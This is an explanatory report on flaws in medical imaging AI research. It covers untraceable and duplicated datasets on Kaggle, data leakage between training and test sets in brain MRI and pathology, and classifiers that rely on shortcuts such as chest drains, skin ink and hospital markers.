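The best-known skin images come from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which supplied images for melanoma detection contests from 2016 to 2020. They are dermoscopic images, close-up photographs taken through a magnifying lens. One of the main sources, HAM10000, has about 10,000 images from Austria and Australia. Pathologists confirmed the diagnosis for just over half of its lesions, and the rest relied on follow-up, expert agreement or another kind of microscopy. These labels are better than those that software extracts from reports. However, the contests reused one another's images, so a developer who combines several years may count the same lesion twice.

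Many of the brain tumour images on Kaggle come from BraTS, a series of contests in which teams outline tumours on MRI scans. Others are single slices saved as ordinary image files. The popular *Brain Tumor MRI Dataset* has about 7,000 slices, each labelled as one of three kinds of tumour or as no tumour. Its uploader assembled it from three earlier sets. One came from 233 patients at two hospitals in China, and the other two came with little information about their patients. Merged sets like this can contain duplicate images and several slices from one patient, which can end up in both the training and test sets.

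### Copies that lose their paperwork

Researchers often get these images from a copy on Kaggle or Hugging Face, a similar site for sharing models and data, rather than from the collection's creators. In *Copycats*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024) searched both sites for copies of widely used medical collections. In May 2024 they found 640 datasets related to ISIC on Kaggle, totalling 2.35 terabytes, compared with 38 gigabytes for the originals. Several of those datasets had been downloaded about 13,000 times and did not state the original source or a licence.

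In October 2024 they counted the copies of other collections on Kaggle:

| Collection | Copies | Size of the original | Total size of the copies | Copies that state a licence | Copies with any description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 47 | 42 GB | 655 GB | 60% | 98% |
| CheXpert | 47 | 440 GB | 342 GB | 19% | 11% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 13 | 554 GB | 62 GB | 46% | 23% |
| HAM10000 | 141 | 3 GB | 468 GB | 43% | 27% |
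| BraTS | 383 | about 52 GB | 7,300 GB | 30% | 92% |

Some copies are useful because the uploaders cropped the images or outlined the lesions, which saves other people work. But anyone who downloads MIMIC-CXR-JPG from its official site must sign an agreement not to share it, so public copies probably break that agreement. Some copies were also mislabeled. A Kaggle dataset titled "ACDC lung" contains heart scans because two unrelated contests had the same initials.

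Losing the patient identifier, the code that links images of the same person, does the most damage because a developer can't split the images by patient without it. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found clear identifiers in six of the ten most-used original collections. They could not say how many copies had dropped the identifiers, because that would have meant downloading and opening each one. Copies can also lose age, sex and scanner type, and then nobody can check whether a model does worse for women or depends on one make of scanner.

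Kaggle gives each dataset a usability score, but an uploader can score 100% while describing the source as vaguely as "uses internet sources". PhysioNet, which hosts MIMIC-CXR, has editors who check each submission and may send it back if the documentation is incomplete. Companies that sell imaging software are less exposed to these problems because they usually have their own hospital data.

A documented source also makes it easier for a collection's creator to notice how others use it. Retraction Watch's *When open data are misused* (2026) describes how a journal asked the psychologist Dorothy Bishop to review a paper. She could tell from the abstract that it used brain scans she had shared on the public repository OpenNeuro four years earlier.

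### Patients nobody can trace

Some datasets on Kaggle have no known creator. *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026) investigated two of them, one on stroke and one on diabetes. The study shows how untraceable data can spread through medical journals, but not how common this is in radiology, because both datasets are tables of patient records rather than images. A stroke table of this kind, such as the one used in *A multi-modal data fusion and real-time monitoring on stroke risk prediction*, lists details such as each person's age, blood glucose and smoking status, and whether they had a stroke.

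Gibson and colleagues checked both datasets against nine criteria on the origin of data, from a reporting guideline for prediction models. Neither dataset met any of them, and neither came with information on when, where, why or how the records were collected. According to Retraction Watch's *'Comically bad' datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, the tables contained thousands of duplicated patient records and very few missing values, whereas real hospital records nearly always have gaps. Duplicates alone would not prove much, because two real patients can have identical entries in a table with few columns. The team suspected fabrication but did not prove it, and concluded that nobody should use the data for research or patient care.

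The preprint, released in February 2026, identified 124 published papers with models built on the two datasets, and the final version identified 125. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* (2026) reports that 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers made practical recommendations. There was evidence that three models had been used in clinical practice, and a medical device patent cited another. Several papers gave conflicting sources for the stroke data. Two referred to clinics in Bangladesh, and another to electronic health records from the consulting firm McKinsey.

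The papers had also been cited in 86 review articles. Adrian Barnett, a statistician on the team, called this "a kind of laundering effect", because few readers of a review go back to the original data. When Gibson and Barnett raised concerns about one paper online, one of its authors defended it by listing 25 other articles that had used the same dataset.

*Scientific Reports* retracted that paper in April 2026 because the authors could not show where the data came from or that the data were accurate. The journal had retracted three of the papers by the time Retraction Watch published its article. In July, the Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2026), where Gibson is a doctoral student, put the total number of retractions at seven. That is about 6% of the papers, although some publishers were still investigating.

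Kaggle told Retraction Watch that the datasets did not break its terms of service. It said that synthetic data are "entirely legitimate" on the site and that people should use them to develop and compare methods, "not as primary evidence for medical research or decision-making". That is reasonable for a site that hosts practice data, but it depends on uploaders, who describe their own datasets, to say which data are synthetic. When Gibson complained, a Kaggle representative said the company was working on ways to make synthetic data easier to spot.

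Gibson and Barnett also found a set of stroke images made up of photographs of faces, not scans. The folder is named "droopy", after the sagging face that a stroke can cause, and its creator says it contains 1,024 images of "different patients". The images include Sylvester Stallone as Rambo, George Clooney, Angelina Jolie and Daniel Craig, several of them more than once. Many of the other pictures show Bell's palsy, a facial nerve weakness that is not a stroke, and some show children and infants.

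A paper in *Scientific Reports* used this folder and a second one to train a model meant to detect strokes in real time. After Retraction Watch asked about the paper, its publisher, Springer Nature, added a note warning readers that the data might be unreliable. Gibson found the paper by searching Google Scholar for "Kaggle" and "stroke". He is now studying how many prediction models rely on data of unknown origin.

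## How do test images leak into training?

Kaggle's *Brain Tumor MRI Dataset* has no patient identifiers, so a developer who trains a network on some of its slices and tests it on the others can't tell whether the same patients appear in both sets. Testing on patients whose scans were also in the training set is a form of data leakage, in which training uses information that would not be available in real use. Leakage usually raises the test score without making the network better at diagnosing new patients.

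### Copies and neighbouring slices

In the simplest case, the same image is in both the training set and the test set. A network with millions of weights can fit individual training images, so it may label a copy correctly without having learned what a tumour looks like. A search for identical files won't find a scan that someone has resized or saved again, because its bytes have changed, so the developer has to compare the pixels.

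Different images of one patient cause a similar problem. An MRI scan is a stack of slices. In the main source of the Kaggle tumour images, the slices are about 7 millimetres apart, so a tumour a few centimetres wide appears in several of them. Neighbouring slices also show the same skull and are taken with the same scanner settings. If one slice goes into training and the next into the test set, the network can label the second by its resemblance to the first. Deleting duplicates does not help, because the two slices are different images.

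### Why a random split fails on 3,064 slices

That main source has 3,064 slices from 233 patients, or about 13 per patient, and each patient has one of three kinds of tumour. Suppose a developer randomly assigns each slice to training with 80% probability and to testing otherwise. For a patient with 13 slices, the chance that all of them go into training is 0.8¹³, or 5.5%, and the chance that all of them go into testing is 0.2¹³, or less than one in a billion. So about 94.5% of such patients have slices in both sets.

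A test slice is free of leakage only if the patient's other 12 slices also landed in the test set, and the chance of that is 0.2¹², or about four in a billion. So practically none of the developer's roughly 613 test slices come from a new patient.

To split by patient, the developer picks about 47 of the 233 patients at random and puts all their slices in the test set. This also gives a more realistic sample size. A network tends to get one patient's slices right or wrong together, so the number of independent test cases is closer to 47 than to 613.

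Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, measured the difference on these same slices. They used five-fold cross-validation: they divided the data into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated until every part had been the test set. In one version they kept each patient's slices in a single part, and in the other they shuffled the slices, which put 224 of the 233 patients in more than one part.

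They trained four CNNs each way and compared their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each category. It was between 92.5% and 94.6% when each patient's slices were kept together and between 96.7% and 98.2% when the slices were shuffled. For one network, shuffling cut the apparent error rate from 6.1% to 1.8%. The networks also seemed better calibrated with shuffled slices. For the same network, the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 3.2 percentage points to 0.3.

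Li and Oluwadare found no exact duplicates in this collection, so copies can't explain the gain. They could not tell whether the networks were recognising a patient's anatomy or the conditions of the scan. A developer who wants to know how well a network will perform on new patients needs to rule out both.

Other studies have found a larger gap. *More slices, less truth* (2022) notes that papers on medical image classification usually report accuracies above 95% when they test on random images, and 60–90% when they test on separate patients. Those papers cover different tasks, so leakage doesn't explain the whole gap.

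*Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer’s Disease* (2022) tried to reproduce a classifier for functional MRI scans that was reported to distinguish Alzheimer's from early mild cognitive impairment with 99.99% accuracy. Splitting the data by person gave much lower scores than the original paper's. Splitting by slice raised the median accuracy across all comparisons to 84%, but accuracy in distinguishing Alzheimer's from early mild cognitive impairment was still only 80%. Splitting by slice may explain part of the original scores, but it did not reproduce them.

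### Mistakes made before the split

A developer can split by patient and still cause leakage by preparing the data in the wrong order. In *Generalizability of Machine Learning Models*, Maleki, Ovens and colleagues (2022) built pairs of models that differed only by a particular mistake and compared their F1 scores.

| Mistake | Task | Apparent rise in F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Oversampling before the split | Predicting whether head and neck cancer will return at the same site, from CT | 71.2% |
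| Augmentation before the split | Telling apart two tissue patterns of lung cancer, from microscope slides | 46.0% |
| One patient's image patches on both sides | The same lung cancer task | 21.8% |
| Feature selection before the split | Predicting three-year survival in head and neck cancer, from CT | 5.0% |

Oversampling means repeating the cases of a rare category until the categories are about the same size. If the developer does this before splitting the data, copies of the same case can end up in both the training and test sets. Augmenting images before the split has a similar effect, because the training set may contain a slightly rotated copy of a test image.

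Feature selection can also leak information from the test images. In radiomics, the researcher keeps only the tumour measurements that seem related to the outcome. Suppose there are 1,000 measurements, none of them related to survival. At the usual 5% level of significance, about 50 will still look related to it by chance. If the researcher selects measurements using all the patients, the chance relationships will hold in the test patients too, because their data influenced the choice. If the researcher uses only the training patients, the relationships will mostly disappear in the test set, as they should.

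The size of each rise depends on the task. The oversampling figure is so large partly because few of the 137 patients had a recurrence and the correctly built model did poorly. Maleki and colleagues repeated the CT experiments 100 times but trained each lung cancer model only once, so chance may have affected the 46.0% and 21.8% figures. Splitting the data by patient before doing anything else, and then using only the training patients, prevents all four mistakes.

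### Tuning on the test set

A test set can also leak through the developer's decisions, even if no test image enters the training set. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a network, each with a true accuracy of 75%, and scores them all on the same 500 test images. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest-scoring version would on average score 3.6 points above its true accuracy.

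Versions of one network make many of the same mistakes, so the real inflation is smaller. But even a small inflation can matter, because Christodoulou and colleagues found that new classifiers led their closest rivals by a median of one point.

Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, lists less obvious versions of the same mistake, such as using the test images to choose a threshold or to decide how much weight to give each of several combined models. To avoid this, Asare made all such choices on the tuning set and ran the test once.

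### Leakage in tissue slides

Pathology slides are especially prone to leakage because each one is too big for a network to process whole and has to be cut into tiles. A scan of 67,727 by 47,543 pixels can yield more than 12,000 tiles of 512 by 512, all from one patient. In *AI slipping on tiles*, Bussola, Maggio and colleagues (2019) ran four classification tasks on tiles from 374 people, splitting them into training and test sets once by tile and once by patient.

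| Task | Accuracy, split by tile | Accuracy, split by patient |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 11 organs the tissue comes from | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Heart failure or not | 98.0% | 92.7% |
| Benign or malignant breast tumour | 99.5% | 87.0% |
| Which of eight kinds of breast tumour | 95.9% | 67.9% |

Splitting by tile barely changed accuracy on the easiest task but greatly inflated it on the hardest. Bussola and colleagues report inflation of "up to 41%", which matches the last row if read as a relative increase, since 95.9 is 41% more than 67.9. Some later papers cite it as 41 percentage points, but the gap in accuracy is 28 points.

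They also showed directly how a network can benefit from leakage. They gave each patient a random diagnosis, applied it to all of that patient's tiles, and trained on these labels. Nothing in the tissue predicts a random label, so a fair test should give a Matthews correlation coefficient near 0, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For benign against malignant, the score was −0.07 when they split by patient and 0.35 when they split by tile. A network can beat chance on random labels only by recognising whose tissue is in a tile and repeating that patient's label from training.

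Large pre-trained networks have not solved this. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) tested seven of them on prostate biopsies from nine patients. A simple classifier using the networks' output identified which of the nine slides a patch came from with 81–90% accuracy, compared with 11% by chance. Accuracy in grading the cancer was 20 to 27 percentage points lower on a new slide than on unseen patches from a slide used in training. Nine slides is a small sample, and new slides are harder for other reasons too, but the gap was large for all seven networks.

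In *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) looked for leakage in the tests of newer models that answer written questions about slides. Many of the training sets and tests draw on the same public archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas. Its barcodes identify the hospital, patient and slide, so they could count the overlaps exactly. One widely used training set included 92.3% of the patients in one popular test, all of the patients in another, and 83.1% of the patients in its own official test set. Another collection kept its training and test patients separate, but every test patient came from a hospital that also supplied training slides, and tissue images contain features that reveal the hospital.

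The effect of this overlap on scores is less clear. Zhang and colleagues tested one published model on both patients from its training set and new patients. In four subsets of the questions, it scored 3 to 8 points higher on the patients from its training set. But each subset had only 14 to 58 cases from new patients, and each gap is smaller than its standard error. One subset also contains another, so the four results are not independent. Comparisons between models are also mixed. On one test, a model with no patient overlap scored 81.2%, while another with 94.3% overlap scored 46.5%.

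### The brain tumour audit

Vangala, Guda and colleagues set out to study how well brain tumour networks transfer from one public dataset to another. When they checked whether two of the datasets were separate, they found most of one inside the other, so in October 2026 they instead published an audit, *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*.

They shrank each image to 64 by 64 pixels, subtracted its average brightness and scaled it so that the squares of its pixel values added up to 1. Multiplying two of these images pixel by pixel and adding the products gives their correlation, which is 1 if they are identical apart from brightness and contrast. The team counted a pair as duplicates if the correlation was at least 0.98.

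In the *Brain Tumor MRI Dataset*, 460 of the 1,600 official test images, or 28.8%, had a near-duplicate among the 5,600 training images. Raising the cut-off for near-duplicates to 0.995 still left 432, so the result does not depend much on the exact threshold. In SARTAJ, a second Kaggle collection, 22.3% of the test images were byte-for-byte identical to a training image.

The larger collection also contains 82.9% of SARTAJ. A researcher who trains on the larger collection and reports "external validation" on SARTAJ is testing largely on images the network may have trained on.

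The team tested their duplicate detector on a collection of children's chest X-rays as a control, to check that it didn't flag distinct images. It found no duplicates. A common alternative, which reduces each image to a short code and compares the codes, flagged 93% of the chest test images as duplicates, since all chest X-rays look much alike at low resolution.

Vangala and colleagues checked for shared patients by matching the Kaggle images to the original release of 3,064 slices, which includes patient codes. They could trace 201 of the 1,600 test images, or 12.6%. Of these, 192 (95.5%) came from a patient who also had a slice in the training set.

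### Diagnosis from file properties

Vangala and colleagues then asked how much of the diagnosis a program could work out without looking at the brain. They gave a gradient-boosted tree each file's width, height, size in bytes, colour mode and compression settings. This kind of program adds up the results of many short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a file is larger than a certain size. They trained the program on the official training files and tested it on the official test files.

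A model given only file properties, and not the images, distinguished tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 0.959, where 0.5 is chance. The best of nine neural networks that were given the images scored 0.989, and two standard ones scored 0.965 and 0.967. On the harder task of identifying the type of tumour, or its absence, the file-property model scored 0.652, where chance is 0.25.

The program succeeded because the tumour-free images came from a different source than nearly all the tumour images, and each source prepared its files differently. In *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026) found that 99% of the tumour-free images were not 512 by 512 pixels, while most of the tumour images were. Their own program separated the two groups with 91.8% accuracy using only each image's dimensions and colour mode.

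The neural networks never receive these file properties, because developers first resize every image to the same dimensions. But resizing and compression leave traces in the pixels, and a network could learn those traces, along with differences in brightness and framing. The file test therefore measures how much a network could gain from recognizing an image's source, but not whether any network does this.

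Duong's team came closer to testing that. They covered the tumours with plain grey and tested networks trained on the uncovered images. The networks still almost never classified these slices as tumour-free, so they must have based that decision mainly on something other than the tumour's appearance. The grey patch still showed the tumour's position and outline, which may have helped.

The file test gave a different result in the chest X-ray control. The program scored 0.992 when the researchers trained and tested it on different parts of the training folder, but 0.496, or chance, on the official test images. File properties were correlated with the diagnosis in the training folder but not in the official test set, so a network that relied on traces of them would do badly on the official test and its developer would notice. The official brain test can't reveal this problem because its images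 have the same correlation as the training images.

### Why deleting the duplicates changed so little

Vangala and colleagues trained the nine networks three times each and scored them on the full test set and on the 1,140 images left after deleting the 460 duplicates. They expected scores to fall without the duplicates, but balanced accuracy rose by 0.009 on average. The best network scored 0.950 on both sets, and the weakest improved from 0.589 to 0.622.

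They offer several possible reasons. The duplicated images may be no easier than the rest, and perhaps harder. Twelve passes through the training set, with random changes to the images each time, may be too few for a network to memorise individual scans. Or the other clues available may make the task so easy that memorising adds nothing.

To look for signs of memorising, they measured how much of each network's decision depended on pixels outside the brain. The share was about the same for duplicated images (29.1%) as for the others (28.1%). To see whether the duplicates were easier, they also tested two general models that had not trained on these collections. The duplicates were easier for one model and harder for the other, so this test was inconclusive.

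Their main argument is that a benchmark can be unsound even if removing duplicates doesn't change the score. Other slices from the same patients are still in the training set, and the difference between the sources remains.

An audit by Duong and colleagues, also published that October, suggests that the duplicates did matter and that the check by Vangala's team was too weak to show it. Duong's team also looked for mirrored and rotated copies, and found that 1,269 of the 1,600 test images (79%) had a copy in training. The split sizes suggest that both teams used the same release. If so, at least 809 of the 1,140 images that Vangala's team kept as clean also had copies in training.

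Duong and colleagues retrained their networks as well as rescoring them. The first version of their study had kept ordinary duplicates in the same cross-validation fold. The second also kept together mirrored and rotated copies and all images that could be traced to the same patient. Accuracy fell by 3 to 8 percentage points. The drop was concentrated in images that had previously had a copy or another slice of the same patient in training, while accuracy on the other images showed no consistent change.

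This is stronger evidence than comparing duplicated test images with clean ones, because the two groups can differ in difficulty. Duong's team made such a comparison in the first version, estimated the inflation at less than half a point, and later called that estimate wrong.

Asare's result on the same collection has this weakness too. On the 773 test images with no detected duplicate or shared patient in training, six networks scored 90.3–91.7%, compared with 94.5–95.6% on the whole test set. Leakage probably explains some of the drop, but many of the 773 images come from a source that is rare in the training set, which would also make them harder.

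Vangala and colleagues audited one family of datasets and warn against taking their rates as typical of medical imaging. Their 95.5% figure also covers only the 12.6% of test images they could trace. Duong's team allowed for mirrored and rotated copies and traced 917 test images, more than half, of which 915 shared a patient with the training set. Nobody can check most of the rest, including all the tumour-free images, because they have no patient codes.

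Researchers do not seem to check for these problems routinely. Duong and colleagues compared their work with seven other studies from 2025 and 2026 that classified brain MRI scans using networks with a simulated quantum circuit. Only one of the seven had split its data by patient, and none reported checking for duplicates.

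## How can a model be right for the wrong reason?

Duong's team tested networks on brain scans with the tumours covered. Those networks were probably relying on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in one dataset but aren't signs of the disease. Splitting the data by patient and deleting duplicates doesn't remove shortcuts, because they come from how hospitals and researchers produced the images.

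Training rewards a network for using any feature that separates the categories. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine that prints a distinctive letter in the corner of the image. A network can reduce its error by responding to the letter, just as it could by responding to cloudy patches in the lungs, and the letter is easier to detect. In a held-out test set from the same hospital, the letter still marks the sickest patients, so a network that relies on it will score well there too.

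A model does not necessarily use a shortcut that is present in the data. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* makes this point and adds that a network may encode which scanner took an image without relying on that information for its diagnosis. Better evidence comes from removing or reversing the shortcut and checking whether the model's performance changes.

### Recognising the hospital

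In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained three versions of the CheXNet design: one on chest X-rays from the NIH, one on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and one on both. They tested each version on held-out images from the two hospitals and on images from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The table gives the AUCs for pneumonia.

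| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test, but it did no better than the single-hospital models when tested on each hospital separately. Its pooled score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images.

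A program could do well on the pooled test without using any information from the lungs, by giving every Mount Sinai image a higher score than every NIH image. About 92% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from the NIH. If every pneumonia image is paired with every image without pneumonia, the program ranks 0.92 × 0.80, or about 74%, of the pairs correctly. In another 25% or so, both images come from the same hospital and tie, which counts as half. The AUC is therefore about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues calculated 0.861.

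The researchers trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. It relied particularly on the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Removing the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from each of 36 regions on average.

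To test whether pneumonia models exploit differences in prevalence between hospitals, researchers built training groups with 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Overall pneumonia prevalence was always 5%, but they varied the split between the hospitals. With 5% at each, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the pooled test and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 on the pooled test and 0.683 in Indiana.

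The rise on the pooled test is strong evidence, because the groups differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. The fall in Indiana is less certain, because that test had only 39 pneumonia cases. Its measured AUC was 0.641, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.73. In the main experiment, the model trained on both hospitals also had the highest AUC in Indiana, so pooling the hospitals may have improved the model while also exaggerating its performance.

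A model can be right for the wrong reason even if it is used only at the hospital where it was trained. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and a neural network correctly identified which of the two each of 6,254 test images came from. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a model could use the make of machine to help predict pneumonia instead of relying on signs of the disease.

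### Signs of treatment and hospital routine

Most of the pneumothorax images in ChestX-ray14 show a chest drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) tested how this affected Zech's public copy of CheXNet. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes, noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, and then recorded whether each pneumothorax image in the test set showed a drain.

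The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a chest drain and 0.77 for cases without. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, and patients with a drain are already being treated, so the model did worst on the patients who most needed it. The labels are less reliable for images without drains, which may account for part of the gap. But in many of the images with drains, the lung had already re-expanded, leaving little pneumothorax to see. Such a high AUC on those images is hard to explain unless the model was detecting the drain.

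Drains can also make a model seem to work better for one sex. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined pneumothorax models that performed differently for men and women in CheXpert, where the share of patients with drains also differs by sex. When the researchers balanced the data by whether patients had drains, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Hospital routine can leave traces in an image that are harder to spot than a tube. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai. From the image alone, its models predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.78, the model of scanner with 1.00, and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority with 0.79. Fractures were more common with some scanners and order types than with others.

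They then tested the fracture model on the same 207 fracture images several times, each time with a different comparison group of images without fractures:

| How they chose the comparison images | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar in weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar in scanner, department, order priority and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

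In the last comparison, the model was no better than chance. Matching on age and sex alone, the more usual precaution, would not have revealed the problem.

This was a simple model. The researchers reduced each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, used a network trained on everyday photographs and summarised its output in ten numbers. They had only 572 fracture images for training. Another hip fracture model, which Gale and colleagues built in Australia, kept an AUC of 0.99 under the same kind of matching, although on fewer variables. It located the hip joint, cropped the image around it and examined the crop at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Cropping removes the edges of the picture, where markers often appear, and the higher resolution preserves fine fracture lines. Gale's team also had about twice as many images and better labels, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most.

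Some of these traces do carry medical information. For example, somebody who has just fallen is more likely to have a fracture. But the doctor already knows about the fall and may count it twice, once from the patient's history and once through the model's score. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with patient details as though the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together, so the double counting reduced performance by a small but measurable amount.

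### Ink and rulers on skin photographs

Researchers can test a suspected shortcut most directly by photographing the same patient with and without it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) did this with a melanoma classifier already approved for sale as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, first without ink and then with the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin. They also cropped the images to remove the ink.

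Ink on the images increased false alarms from 17 to 58 out of 107 benign moles, lowering specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%. Cropping the images reduced false alarms to 3. The AUC fell much less, from 0.969 to 0.922, because the ink raised the scores of both moles and melanomas, and most melanomas still ranked higher. The researchers suspect that ink was more common in the melanoma images used for training.

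Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, ran a similar test with scale bars, the small rulers that some cameras add to skin images. They digitally added six manufacturers' scale bars to photographs of 130 lesions and gave the images to a classifier already on the market. Specificity was 87.9% without a scale bar. Four of the six bars reduced it to between 0% and 43.9%, so in the worst case the classifier flagged every benign mole. The other two had no significant effect on specificity, so a developer who tested only those would have concluded that scale bars were harmless.

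### When the two classes come from different places

The worst case is a dataset in which every image with the disease comes from one source and every image without it comes from another. Any difference between the sources then predicts the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many published COVID-19 classifiers had this problem, and they built two datasets to study it:

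- Dataset I copied the usual approach. It had 408 COVID-19 X-rays from an online collection, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 X-rays from ChestX-ray14 as the negative cases.
- Dataset II looked safer because both kinds of image came from the region of Valencia in Spain and from the same research team. It had 1,596 COVID-19 X-rays and 96,270 negative ones. However, the negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two groups dated from different periods.

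They trained DenseNet-121 on each dataset and tested it on held-out images from the same dataset and on images from the other. The network trained on Dataset I did very well on its own test images but lost half of its predictive performance on Dataset II. If they measured performance as how far the AUC was above chance, this would be like a drop from 0.99 to about 0.75. The network trained on Dataset II also did well on its own test images and poorly on the other dataset, so using data from one region did not prevent the problem.

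DeGrave and colleagues then checked other explanations for the drop. A very large network might be unusually prone to shortcuts, so they tried AlexNet and a much simpler model that fitted only the last layer, but the drop was no smaller. Training the network to recognise COVID-19 alone, instead of 15 findings at once, did not help either. The two datasets might also have defined the disease differently. Images in scientific papers tend to show visible signs of COVID-19, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some of those patients may have had clear lungs. The drop remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

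To see which features the networks were using, the researchers produced heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the score. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, the edges of the picture, the left and right markers, and arrows drawn on the images for publication.

They also trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network edits images and another learns to distinguish edited images from real ones. The first learned to make COVID-negative X-rays look as if they came from the positive group, and a matching pair learned the reverse. Training also penalised the editing networks if converting an image one way and then back did not restore the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes. The edits therefore show how the two groups differ.

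When the GAN turned a negative image into a positive one, it made the lungs cloudier, which is a real sign of COVID-19. It also added or removed markers and changed the brightness along the borders. The researchers' classifiers reliably assigned the edited images to the new group. This confirms that the GAN had changed features the classifiers used, but it doesn't separate the effect of the lungs from that of the markers.

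Researchers edited X-rays by hand to test what a COVID-19 classifier was relying on. They swapped the markers that label left or right between one positive and one negative X-ray. The classifier's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's score by more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's score by more. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they usually appear in the positive images, multiplied the classifier's odds of COVID-19 by about 700.

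### Shortcuts that work at a new hospital too

External validation exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front) in images from hospitals they had not trained on. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both the training hospital and the new one, or if both hospitals use the front-to-back view for sicker patients, a classifier can rely on these cues and still look accurate at the new hospital.

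They concluded that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance, because half of it disappeared on the other dataset and some of the rest probably came from shortcuts that both datasets share. They did not measure how much came from shared shortcuts, so "a minority" is a reasonable inference.

Chest drains are probably the clearest example. Doctors in many hospitals use them to treat pneumothorax, so a model that detects drains may pass a test for pneumothorax on stored images from any of those hospitals. Zech and colleagues warn that such a model could fail in an emergency department, where patients arrive without a drain. To find such a shortcut, somebody has to suspect it and test the model on suitable cases, such as untreated patients.

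### Can heat maps reveal shortcuts?

DeGrave and colleagues argue that developers should have to use explanation methods such as heat maps before a model reaches the clinic. In their study, the maps helped identify which features to test. The maps in the skin ink study also highlighted the violet markings, and cropping the images then confirmed that the markings were the cause.

A heat map shows which pixels influenced the network's prediction, but not what the network found in them. If the map highlights the lungs, the network may have found pneumonia, a chest drain or traces of how the hospital processes its images. By looking at the images themselves, Zech and colleagues discovered that the colours in Mount Sinai's emergency department images were inverted, so that air appeared white.

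Some developers show a heat map beside each prediction, hoping that a doctor will notice when the model is relying on the wrong part of the image. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested this narrower use of heat maps. The researchers trained a CNN and a vision transformer on ChestX-ray14 and tested them on images from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi, with each model making 303,768 decisions.

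They scored each map by dividing the share of its colour that fell on the chest by the share of the picture the chest filled. If the chest fills half the picture and gets 80% of the colour, the score is 1.6. They then checked whether the score was higher when the model correctly flagged a disease than when it raised a false alarm.

On the NIH images, the CNN's maps were no better than chance at separating correct flags from false alarms (AUC 0.484), while the model's own confidence had an AUC of 0.646. Adding the map score to a warning system based on confidence did not raise its AUC by more than 0.011 at any hospital. In Hanoi it made the CNN's warning system worse, because maps concentrated on the chest had been slightly more common among false alarms at the NIH but were more common among correct flags in Hanoi. Keeping the half of the CNN's flags with the highest confidence cut the share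 of false alarms in Hanoi from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the best maps cut it to 50.3%.

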